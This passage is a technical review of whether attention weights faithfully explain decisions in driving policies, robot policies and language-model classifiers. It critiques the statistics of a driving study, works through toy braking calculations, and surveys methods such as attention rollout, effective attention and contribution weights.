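During the first training stage of SCULPT-VLA, a mask blocks attention between several of the groups, so a share of zero there reflects the mask, not learning. Li and colleagues treat the weights as a description of where information can flow, and they use separate interventions to test whether the policy uses that information.

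*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead weights the attention by its gradient, so an image patch counts for more if it has more influence on the predicted action. The scores are rescaled to sum to one and then assigned to objects according to how much of each patch an object covers. A patch with a score of 0.10 that is 60% covered by a bowl adds 0.06 to the bowl's share. The score is no longer a pure attention weight, so a patch that gets a lot of attention can end up with a low score. Large objects still have an advantage, since they cover more patches.

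Darwish and colleagues group the objects by their role in the instruction: the named objects, the strongest competitor, everything else and the robot's gripper. They use each group's share of attention to stop a robot that is about to fail. A monitor that tracked only the share of the named objects caught between 40% and 82% of failures, depending on the policy, while one that tracked all four roles over time caught between 87% and 100%. In most of the failures it didn't catch, the policy attended to the right object but the robot physically missed it.

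### Averaging over time

A feature group's average share of attention depends on which situations the policy meets, so the sample has to be large enough to represent them. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* checks this by comparing each agent's average weights with a reference based on 10,000 samples, using half the sum of the absolute differences. With more than 500 samples, the difference was within 1% for every agent. A driving policy might need many more timesteps. Neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical, so adding scenarios would help more than adding timesteps.

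An average also loses the order of events. Darwish and colleagues keep the whole time course and compare it with that of a successful run, stretching or compressing time so a slow run can match a fast one. When they compared the runs at fixed times instead, the detection rate for one of the four policies fell from 96% to 60%.

Time matters even more when studying how attention responds to events. Benabdelouahad and colleagues tested whether other road users get more weight when a collision is near. They converted the time to collision (TTC) into a risk score, 1 − TTC/3, limited to values between 0 and 1. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and other road users' share of the attention weight. This correlation compares rank orders, and it is 1 if the two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

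The correlation was only 0.088 across all 3,676 pooled timesteps, but it averaged 0.291 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.442) when computed separately within each of the 31 scenarios where risk varied substantially.

Pooling can hide a relationship because scenes differ in their typical risk and typical attention. Here is an invented example with two scenes and two moments in each:

| Scene | Risk | Share of other road users |
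|---|---|---|
| Crowded car park, earlier | 0.0 | 10% |
| Crowded car park, later | 0.2 | 12% |
| Fast road with one car ahead, earlier | 0.6 | 3% |
| Fast road with one car ahead, later | 0.8 | 5% |

The share rises with risk in both scenes, so the correlation within each scene is 1. Across all four moments, the correlation is −0.6, because the car park has many vehicles and little risk.

To average correlations, Benabdelouahad and colleagues used the Fisher z-transform. Correlations can't go beyond 1 or −1, so they bunch up near those limits, and the transform stretches the scale there. With ρ_i as the correlation in scenario i and N as the number of scenarios, the formulas are:

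z_i = arctanh(ρ_i) = ½ ln((1 + ρ_i) / (1 − ρ_i))

z̄ = (1/N) Σ_i z_i

ρ̄ = tanh(z̄)

For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3 become 1.099, 0.424 and −0.310. Their mean is 0.404, which converts back to 0.38. The simple average of the original correlations is 0.30.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe the pooled figure as an underestimate by a factor of 3.3. However, the pooled figure covers all 50 scenarios, while the within-scenario figure leaves out the 19 in which risk hardly varied, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. Pooling only the timesteps of the other 31 scenarios would show how much of it pooling does explain. Benabdelouahad and colleagues are still probably right to prefer the within-scenario figure, because the question is whether attention shifts as a particular scene becomes dangerous.

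They also controlled for the number of vehicles, because dangerous moments may have more vehicles around, which would fill more tokens and could raise the share by itself. The correlation fell only from 0.262 to 0.247.

The confidence interval seems reasonable too. Treating each timestep as an independent observation would give an interval from about 0.25 to 0.33. The reported interval is about four times as wide, which suggests that it reflects the differences between scenarios, as it should.

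The claim that 80.6% of the individual scenarios show a significant correlation is less well supported. With 80 independent timesteps, a correlation above about 0.22 is significant under a standard test. But at ten timesteps per second, risk and attention barely change from one timestep to the next. If each has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring timesteps, 80 timesteps hold about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the threshold rises to about 0.7. Many of the 31 scenarios would presumably fall below it.

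The road's share of attention fell as risk rose, which Benabdelouahad and colleagues present as a complementary result. It isn't independent evidence, though, because the shares add up to a fixed total. When one group's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, and the largest share can fall the furthest.

### Controls

Uniform weights are the simplest control. The size correction already includes them, but they are also useful for interpreting other summaries. Benabdelouahad and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the weight was spread over the five groups. It runs from 0 bits when one group has all the weight to 2.32 bits when all five have equal shares, and it averaged 1.77 bits in calm phases and 1.80 in dangerous ones. These averages don't by themselves show that the layer spreads its weight widely, because uniform weights over the 280 tokens would give only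 1.33 bits. Most of the tokens describe the road, so a layer that made no distinctions between tokens would look more focused than this one.

An untrained network is a stricter control, because random keys and queries already give some groups more weight than others. The ten route tokens describe neighbouring points on one line, so their scores will tend to be high or low together. If the untrained network gave the route 12%, training would account for much less of the complete policy's 16.4% than a comparison with 3.6% suggests. The three driving policies share a design and a seed, so one untrained network could be the starting point for all of them. Benabdelouahad and colleagues did not compare their policies with an untrained network.

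Training from several seeds shows how much the shares vary by chance. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same expert, changing only the seed. They confirmed with a formal verification tool that some of these networks visited the same states and chose the same actions in them. Yet the features that ranked as most important differed between these networks. Gross and colleagues ranked features by gradients, not attention weights, so the size of the effect may be different here. Reinforcement learning probably adds to the variation, since each policy also collects its own training data.

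Benabdelouahad and colleagues analysed one policy per reward. They argue that only the reward can explain the differences between the three policies, because all three share a seed. But the shared seed fixes only the starting point. Once the rewards differ, the policies collect different experience, and a small early difference can grow during training. Attributing the gap between 33.5% and 16.4% to the reward requires knowing how much the route's share varies among policies trained with the same reward. The paper's accuracy figures are averages over three seeds per reward, so the additional policies seem to exist already.

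There is another reason to doubt that the route's share tracks the reward for navigation. According to the paper, the minimal and complete rewards have identical route terms, yet the route's share differs between them by a factor of two. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty for short times to collision, which they think draws weight away from the route. They may be right, but then we can't infer from a low route share that the reward for navigation was weak.

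The penalty for leaving the route may also have differed between the policies. Charraut and colleagues, who supplied the basic and minimal policies, give it as 0.6, not 0.2. If their figure is correct, the minimal policy was trained with three times the penalty that the paper states for the complete one, which alone might explain the larger share. But one of the two papers may contain a misprint.

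The policies also see different scenes, even when they start from the same position. Charraut and colleagues compared each policy's progress along the route with that of the human driver in the recording. The policy trained with the basic reward got 79% as far as the human, and the one trained with the minimal reward got 165% as far. A policy that covers half the distance will meet different traffic and stretches of road. A better control would be to record the inputs once and run all three networks on them, so that any difference in the shares comes from the networks. Some of those inputs would be unfamiliar to the policies that didn't drive there, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with recordings from each policy.

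This problem is worst for the basic policy, which Benabdelouahad and colleagues ran on only three scenarios, totaling 157 timesteps. Two of the three ended in a crash, although the policy completes 96.7% of episodes overall, so these scenarios are far from typical. The gap between the basic and minimal policies in the road's share depends heavily on which scenarios are used. Overall, the gap is 20.5 percentage points (63.2% for basic and 42.7% for minimal), but it is only 7.4 points (47.6% and 40.2%) in the one scenario for which the paper prints the road's share for all three policies.

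### Scenarios chosen by their outcome

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that the complete policy's attention to other road users rises by 77% under threat, from 3.9% to 6.8%. They measured this in the 16 scenarios where the correlation between risk and attention was above 0.3. Choosing scenarios this way almost guarantees a rise, because some would show a high correlation by chance even if risk had no effect on attention. The average correlation of 0.291 over all 31 scenarios is a fairer summary.

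We also can't infer much about the collision penalty from this rise, because the minimal policy trained without that penalty and had a larger proportional rise of 89%, from 2.5% to 4.6%.

A similar problem affects the paper's "vigilance prior", the idea that the collision penalty teaches a policy to watch other road users even when there is no danger. In 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm timesteps, the complete policy gave other road users more weight in calm phases than the minimal policy did. The paper reports an average gap of 151%, but this average leaves out the 10 scenarios where the gap was absent or reversed. If the two policies were equally likely to come out ahead in each scenario, the complete policy would still do so in at least 16 of 26 about one time in six.

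Averaging percentages also inflates the gap, because a tiny share in the minimal policy can produce a huge percentage. The paper lists three scenarios with gaps of 86%, 564% and 129%, which average 260%. In the second, the minimal policy's share was only 0.6%. Averaging the shares before comparing them gives a gap of 124% for the same three scenarios. Over all 50 scenarios and all phases, the share for other road users was 5.6% in the complete policy and 4.2% in the minimal policy, so it was about a third higher in the complete policy.

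In five of the scenarios where the complete policy's attention followed risk, the minimal policy's correlation was negative. In one, the correlation was 0.61 for the complete policy and −0.39 for the minimal policy. Benabdelouahad and colleagues regard these reversals as the strongest evidence that the reward changes the attention strategy and not just its strength. They credit the reward because the two policies faced "identical inputs", but elsewhere they acknowledge that the policies followed different paths through the same scenarios. One car may have been braking behind a truck while the other was already past it. At least one of the five is also too weak to count as a reversal, since the minimal policy's correlation was only −0.08.

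None of these measurements involves an intervention, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues don't claim that the weights explain decisions. They say they study how the reward shapes representations, a claim they call "narrower and distinct". The within-scenario correlation is their best evidence on that question, because it covers many scenarios and has a plausible confidence interval.

They also recommend attention analysis to developers as a practical diagnostic. If a reward is meant to promote safety, they suggest checking whether the policy gives more attention weight to other road users. This would be a reasonable way to notice a change between two versions of a policy. It can't confirm that the new version drives more safely, or even that it takes other road users into account, because later layers may ignore what the attention layer passes on.

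## Why a large weight need not mean that the action depends on the group

An attention layer multiplies each group's weight by the group's content, so each group's effect on the action depends on both. A display of attention weights leaves out the content.

Suppose the three-group driving policy gives road geometry a weight of 0.70, nearby vehicles 0.10 and the route 0.20. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each group's content be a single number, the amount by which it would change the brake score at full weight. The road's content is 0.1, the vehicles' is 8 because a car has stopped ahead, and the route's is −0.5. The brake score is then

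0.70 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.20 × (−0.5) = 0.07 + 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.77

and a sigmoid turns it into a braking probability of 0.68. The road has seven times the weight of the vehicles, but the vehicles contribute about eleven times as much to the score. Setting one group's content to zero, with all three weights unchanged, confirms this:

| Feature group | Weight | Content | Contribution to score | Braking probability with content at zero |
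|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Nearby vehicles | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Route | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.70 |

Without the vehicles' content, the policy is almost evenly split between braking and not braking. Without the road's, it behaves almost as before.

### Removing a group and rescaling the rest

Another way to test whether the action depends on the road is to delete the road's token. The softmax then divides all the weight between the other two groups, so the vehicles' weight rises from 0.10 to 0.33 and the route's from 0.20 to 0.67. The brake score becomes 2.33 and the braking probability 0.91.

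The road's content slightly favours braking, and removing it without rescaling lowers the probability of braking only from 0.68 to 0.67. The rise to 0.91 comes from the rescaling, which more than triples the weight on the vehicles' content. Comparing 0.91 with the original 0.68 could therefore wrongly suggest that the road counts strongly against braking.

The rescaled result still contains some information, because the road's token lowers the braking probability by taking weight that would otherwise go to the vehicles. But the figure of 0.91 combines this effect with the loss of the road's content, and a reader can't separate the two. Anyone who tests a policy by removing groups should therefore say whether the remaining weights were rescaled, and preferably report the result both ways. Reliance also includes both effects, because a new input changes the road's key as well as its content.

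A group's weight can even fall while its contribution to the score rises. Suppose the car gets closer to the stopped vehicle, which raises the vehicles' content from 8 to 20. At the same moment, a sharp bend comes into view, which raises the road's weight to 0.85 and halves the other two weights, to 0.05 for the vehicles and 0.10 for the route. The vehicles' contribution still rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

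### Arguments for and against an action

The route has twice the weight of the vehicles, but it lowers the brake score. Softmax weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a group raises or lowers an action's score. In a policy with several actions, the stopped car might also raise the score for braking and lower the score for accelerating, but it has only one weight.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often large attention weights are misleading in text and image models. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. With raw attention weights, confidence rose instead in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. They also repeated the test after multiplying each weight by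 its gradient, which measures how the output would change if the weight grew. Confidence then rose in only 2%, 3% and 6% of cases.

Some of the failures come from inputs that barely affect the prediction, rather than from inputs that count strongly against it. The test records only the direction of the change, so if the top input has almost no influence, the result is close to chance. A second result from Liu and colleagues suggests that this happens often. When they multiplied the weights by the absolute value of the gradient, the failures fell to 15%, 7% and 25%, even though the scores still couldn't be negative. Raw weights therefore seem to fail both because they lack a sign and because they are often largest for inputs that matter little.

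### Two groups with the same content

Suppose the policy receives the vehicle measurements twice, once from radar and once from a camera, and the two always agree. If the radar and camera tokens both have a content of 8, together they contribute 0.80 to the score whether their weights are 0.10 and 0, 0.05 and 0.05, or 0.01 and 0.09. Two policies trained from different seeds could learn different splits and drive identically. From the weights, one would appear to rely on radar and the other on the camera.

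The split between the two weights matters if the sensors stop agreeing, for example because the camera fails. As long as the sensors agree, it makes sense to report the sum of the weights, but the designer must know that the groups overlap to do this.

Overlap can also be less obvious. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that many different sets of weights give the same output when a layer has enough tokens. The output is a weighted sum of n value vectors with d entries each. If n is greater than d + 1, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output or the total weight of 1. Since softmax weights are all positive, they stay positive if the change is small enough.

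The driving policies of Benabdelouahad and colleagues have 280 tokens. If their value vectors had 64 entries, as in the language model BERT, there would be at least 215 independent ways to change the attention weights without changing the output. A layer with three tokens and value vectors of the same size usually has none, which is one advantage of using a few large groups. The proof shows only that the alternative weights would have given the same output, not that the network could have produced them from the same inputs.

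Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. If the radar and camera are the only groups that overlap, each gets an effective attention of 0.05, however the network divided the 0.10 between them. In BERT, effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts grew longer. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so its values can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights remain a probability distribution.

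### Tokens that hold other groups' information

Suppose an earlier layer mixes vehicle information into the road token, making it 90% road and 10% vehicles. If the later steps are linear, the token's content rises from 0.1 to 0.89. With a weight of 0.70, the token now contributes 0.62 to the brake score, of which 0.56 comes from the vehicles. A display would show the full 0.62 as coming from the road. Memory can have the same effect.

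Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each token in BERT still came from its own word. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. Still, a simple learned transformation could identify the original word for 93% of the tokens in the last layer. A token can therefore remain recognisable as "the road" even when most of its information comes from other groups.

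Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods for tracing weights back through the layers to the inputs. Both average the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix W of the weights between tokens. To allow for skip connections, they replace W with

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that half of each token comes from the attention layer and half comes unchanged from the layer below. The first method, attention rollout, multiplies the matrices of successive layers, as Horsch and colleagues do with their masks:

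R = A_L × A_{L−1} × … × A_1

Each entry of R is the sum, over all paths from one input to one output, of the product of the weights along each path. The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest amount that could flow between an input and an output. If the only path has weights of 0.4 and 0.5, rollout gives 0.2 and flow gives 0.4. Flow is much slower to compute because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

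Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer network that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
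| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tracing helps a great deal in the higher layers, where the tokens are mixtures of inputs. But the raw weights of the first layer did almost as well as the best traced scores. This supports reading weights from a layer whose tokens still correspond to named inputs.

The methods helped less with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on the sentiment of 100 sentences, comparing the scores with gradients instead of blanked-out words. Every correlation was between 0.08 and 0.14, with or without tracing.

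Rollout and flow follow the attention weights through the layers but ignore the size and sign of the content. In the braking example, which has only one attention layer, they would still rank the road first. They also assume that attention and the skip connection contribute equally, although the actual proportions depend on the lengths of the vectors. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because of these simplifications.

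### Large weights on nearly empty content

Language models often put most of their attention weight on a token that contributes very little, called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in widely used language models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads. A common explanation, which also underlies Ran-Milo's proof, is that a head's weights must add up to one, so any spare weight still has to go to some token.

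If a sink's value vector is short, the sink adds little to the layer's output even when its weight is large. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality, which implies that the length of the output can't exceed the sum of each token's weight times the length of its value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 can therefore add at most 0.009 to that length. But *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output, so we can't tell from the weight alone whether a sink contributes a little or a lot.

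Su and colleagues describe one test for sinks that picks out tokens whose total weight is far above the average, for example 1,000 times as high. No token could reach that threshold in the driving policies with 280 tokens, because even a token with all the weight would have only 280 times the average. Comparing the weights with the size of the content makes more sense for such policies.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, do this by replacing the weight a_g with the length of the weighted content:

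‖a_g f(x_g)‖

Here x_g is the token's input and f(x_g) is its content after the layer's value and output matrices. In BERT, the separator tokens between passages had large weights but short vectors f(x_g). The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens and −0.06 for ordinary words. Across all tokens, the lengths within a head typically varied by only about 22% around their mean. The lengths could differ more in a policy that encodes each feature group with a separate network.

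They also used the scores to match words in a German-to-English translation system. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with weighted lengths. This is a real improvement, but the error rate measures agreement with reference translations of individual words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

In the braking example, the weighted lengths are 0.07 for the road, 0.80 for the vehicles and 0.10 for the route, or 7%, 82% and 10% of their sum. The vehicles now correctly come first. But lengths are never negative, so the route still appears to support braking. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, this correction and raw weights were among the worst methods for identifying the direction of an effect.

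Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the direction of the content. Writing z for the layer's output and v_g for the group's content, they define

c_g = a_g × (‖v_g‖ / ‖z‖) × cos(v_g, z)

The cosine is positive if the content points in the same direction as the output and negative if it points the other way. These scores sum to 1 and can be negative. In the braking example, they are 0.09 for the road, 1.04 for the vehicles and −0.13 for the route.

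In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token had an average weight of 0.708 but an average contribution of only 0.142. For the other tokens, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution. Adding the length of the content raised this to 58%, and adding its direction instead raised it to 83%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also set the contents of selected tokens to zero in four language models, leaving the sinks in place. Their scores identified the important tokens better than raw weights or weighted lengths.

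However, a token that contributes little can still be useful. Shrinking the first token's value vector in LLaMA made the model's predictions steadily worse. That vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, and it may cancel the combined effect of many small, uninformative weights. An analyst who finds a sink in a driving policy should therefore test the policy without it before dismissing it.

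### Content that later layers ignore

Weighted lengths and contribution weights measure a group's effect on the output of the attention layer, but later layers may not use all of that output. For example, each group's content could have a second entry that the critic uses but that doesn't affect the brake score. The contents could then be (0.1, 6) for the road, (8, 0) for the vehicles and (−0.5, 0) for the route.

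The brake score is still 0.77, and the vehicles still account for nearly all of it. But the weighted length is now 4.2 for the road and 0.80 for the vehicles, and contribution weights give the road 97% and the vehicles 3%. Both methods correctly show that the road dominates the layer's output, but they are misleading about braking because most of the road's content has no effect on it. This could easily happen in a policy whose actor and critic share an attention layer.

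### A mathematical comparison of explanations

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a model small enough to include the later layer in the formulas. It classifies texts using a single attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output. With one head, the model computes

f = w·z, where z = Σ_t a_t v_t

Here a_t is the weight of token t, v_t is its value vector, and the learned vector w turns the layer's output into a score. The text counts as positive if f is above zero. In the braking example, f is the brake score and w·v_t is the single number used for each group's content.

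An explanation based on attention reports a_t, or its average or maximum over the heads. It involves neither v_t nor w. An explanation based on gradients asks how f responds to a small change in the token's input vector e_t. The answer is

∇f = a_t W_vᵀ w + (a_t / √d) (w·v_t − f) W_kᵀ q

where W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query, and d is its number of entries. The part with W_v is the effect of changing the token's content while the weights stay fixed. The part with W_k is the effect of changing the weights while the contents stay fixed.

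A group's attention weight can affect the action in the opposite direction to its content. The road's content favours braking, but a slight rise in the road's score before the softmax makes braking less likely, because it takes attention weight from the vehicles. The brake score changes at a rate of a_t (w·v_t − f) = 0.70 × (0.1 − 0.77) = −0.47 per unit of the road's score.

Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words from a text and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs. The coefficient of each word serves as its importance. For long texts in which every word is different, they show that the coefficient is approximately

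β_t ≈ 1.5 × (a_t w·v_t − a′_t w·v′_t)

where a′_t and v′_t belong to the token that LIME puts in place of the removed word. If the replacement contributes nothing, the coefficient is 1.5 times the word's contribution to the score. If w·v_t is zero, the word's attention weight drops out of the formula, however large it is. The result also depends on the replacement, so a badly chosen one can distort it.

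The approximation relies on having so many tokens that replacing one barely changes the sum in the softmax. That isn't true with three feature groups, as deleting the road showed. The contributions a_t w·v_t are exact for any number of groups, as long as the output is a linear function of z. A policy with nonlinear layers after the attention layer has no single vector w, so an analyst would need to change the inputs and run the network again.

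Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more insight than attention weights, since both take the later layer into account and can be negative. Their formulas support this for the model they studied, which has no skip connections and no nonlinear layers after attention. The formulas don't establish that either method gives the correct explanation, and the two methods differ.

Weights can still be informative because both parts of the gradient contain a_t as a factor. If a token's weight is near zero, a small change in its input has little effect on f unless the other factors are very large. But a larger change may raise the weight. For example, an empty lane might get almost no attention, but the policy could still respond strongly if a truck appeared in it.

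Lopardo and colleagues also trained a six-layer classifier on film reviews. For one negative review, they compared the average weights in the first layer with the LIME coefficients. The correlation was −0.42, but it rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. In that review, the weights were a fair guide to how much each word mattered, but not to whether it made the review look positive or negative.

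## What experiments on language models found about attention as explanation

The braking examples show how a large weight can mislead, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Most of this evidence comes from text classifiers, and much of it from a dispute that began in 2019. The early experiments mainly used recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced in language work. These experiments are still useful here because most need little more than a trained model with an attention layer, so a reader could repeat them on a policy.

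### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models on tasks such as judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital records. Their main model starts with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and so mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. An attention layer and a prediction layer follow. They compared this model with a simpler one that processes each word separately before the attention layer and classifies texts about equally well.

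They first checked whether the attention weights rank words in the same order as two other measures. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when one word is deleted. The other measure is the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives averages for one of the two classes in each task.

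| Task | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | BiLSTM, gradient | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

In the simpler model, this gradient has the attention weight as a factor, which guarantees some of the agreement in the last column. But leave-one-out scores, which don't hold the weights fixed, also agreed much better with attention in the simpler model (by about 0.375 on average). Long texts contain many unimportant words, and their ranking is mostly noise, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace doubt that noise explains the low figures, because gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention. They accept that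 attention might identify the top few words correctly.

Next, they kept the word vectors and shuffled the weights among them, 100 times per text. In one negative film review, the median change in the output was only 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when a single word had a large weight. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling changed the output a lot for these, probably because a few words are almost enough to make the diagnosis.

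In their third test, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the model's output by no more than 0.01. In one review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacement weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, they found replacement weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

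This search is easy to do by hand for the braking example, where the contents are 0.1 for the road, 8 for the vehicles and −0.5 for the route. The original weights, in the same order, are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, and they give a brake score of 0.77. Weights of 0, 0.149 and 0.851 give the same score, at a divergence of 0.35 from the originals, and a display of them would put the route first. Weights of 0.915, 0.085 and 0 also give 0.77, but a display of them would put the road first. Across all the weights that give this score, the road's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.915, while the vehicles' weight stays between 0.085 and 0.149. So even when very different weights give the same score, not every weight is arbitrary.

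### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs, whatever those inputs contain. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. In some of the models, the last attention layer weighs sentences, usually ten or fewer, which is about the number of feature groups in a policy.

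Researchers set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In the sentence models with recurrent encoders, it changed in only 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Removing a randomly chosen weight changed the prediction even less often. On the topic data, 8.7% of decisions changed only when the researchers removed the largest weight, and 1.3% only when they removed the random one.

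Redundancy probably explains part of this result, since several sentences may each reveal the topic. The rescaling makes the test especially insensitive to redundancy. In the notation of the braking example, removing a group with weight a and content c, and rescaling the rest, changes the score f by

a (f − c) / (1 − a)

Removing a group has no effect when the group's content equals the overall score, however large the group's weight. For example, if radar and camera are the only inputs and always agree, removing either one changes nothing.

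Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one at a time until the model's decision changed. A good ranking of the weights by importance should need few removals. They compared the order given by attention with a random order and with the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but often more than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the number of documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention was at least 1.6 times the number where it needed more.

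The results here also depended on how much the encoder mixed information between words. When a recurrent encoder had processed the whole text, removing most of the words' attention weights often left the decision unchanged. When the encoder could mix only neighbouring words, the decision changed after fewer removals. Without an encoder, it changed after far fewer, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as the gradient. Multiplying the weight by the gradient was often better still.

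### Weights that a model would learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replacement weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the input, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

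"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The simplest is to retrain the model with all attention weights frozen at equal values. If it does as well as before, the task doesn't need attention and is a poor place to study it. The second is to train the model with several random seeds, eight in the paper, and measure how much the attention weights vary when only the seed changes. On short film reviews the weights were surprisingly stable. On records of patients without diabetes they varied a lot, so finding very different weights that give the same prediction is less remarkable there.

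The third test fixes the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately, then trains that network on the task. The network does well only if the weights are higher for useful words. The fourth test trains an adversary, a complete model that learns to match the original's predictions while making its weights as different as possible. Training minimises the difference in predictions minus λ times a measure of the difference in weights, where λ sets how much the difference in weights counts.

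The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Guided by equal weights | Guided by learned weights | Guided by adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
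| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two sets of news texts, including the baseball and hockey posts, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both sets. One of them had the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's paper, and it no longer counts as evidence against attention as explanation.

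Attention passed the guide test on all four remaining tasks, since the learned attention weights were better guides than equal weights. The adversary's weights were much worse guides on three of the four tasks, though on diabetes the adversary was a weaker model, with an F1 of 0.690.

The adversaries' results also supported Jain and Wallace on one point, that a model can learn very different weights and still predict equally well. On long film reviews, one adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On most tasks, though, different weights changed the predictions more than the text-by-text search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the finding that such different weights can predict equally well should caution anyone looking for the one faithful interpretation.

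The guide test shows that the weights highlight words that are useful for the task. It doesn't settle whether the original model relied on those words, since its output could have depended on something else. For a driving policy, a similar result would mean that the weights highlight the inputs a good driver needs.

### How training affects what the weights show

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, investigated why replacing the attention weights has so little effect. They passed each word's BiLSTM vector through the final layer by itself, as if it had all the attention. In the standard model, most words gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text, so averaging their vectors with different weights hardly changes the prediction.

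They then added a training penalty that keeps each word's vector close to its original input. The table shows the F1 scores and the drops when they changed the weights after training, all in percentage points and averaged over five runs.

| Task and model | F1 | Drop with equal weights | Drop with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, standard | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Short film reviews, with penalty | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
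| Long film reviews, standard | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Long film reviews, with penalty | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |

The penalty made predictions depend much more on the weights and lowered the score by about one point, but this doesn't mean the weights rank the words correctly. Adding recurrent layers made predictions depend less on the weights. On long film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the standard model's score by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

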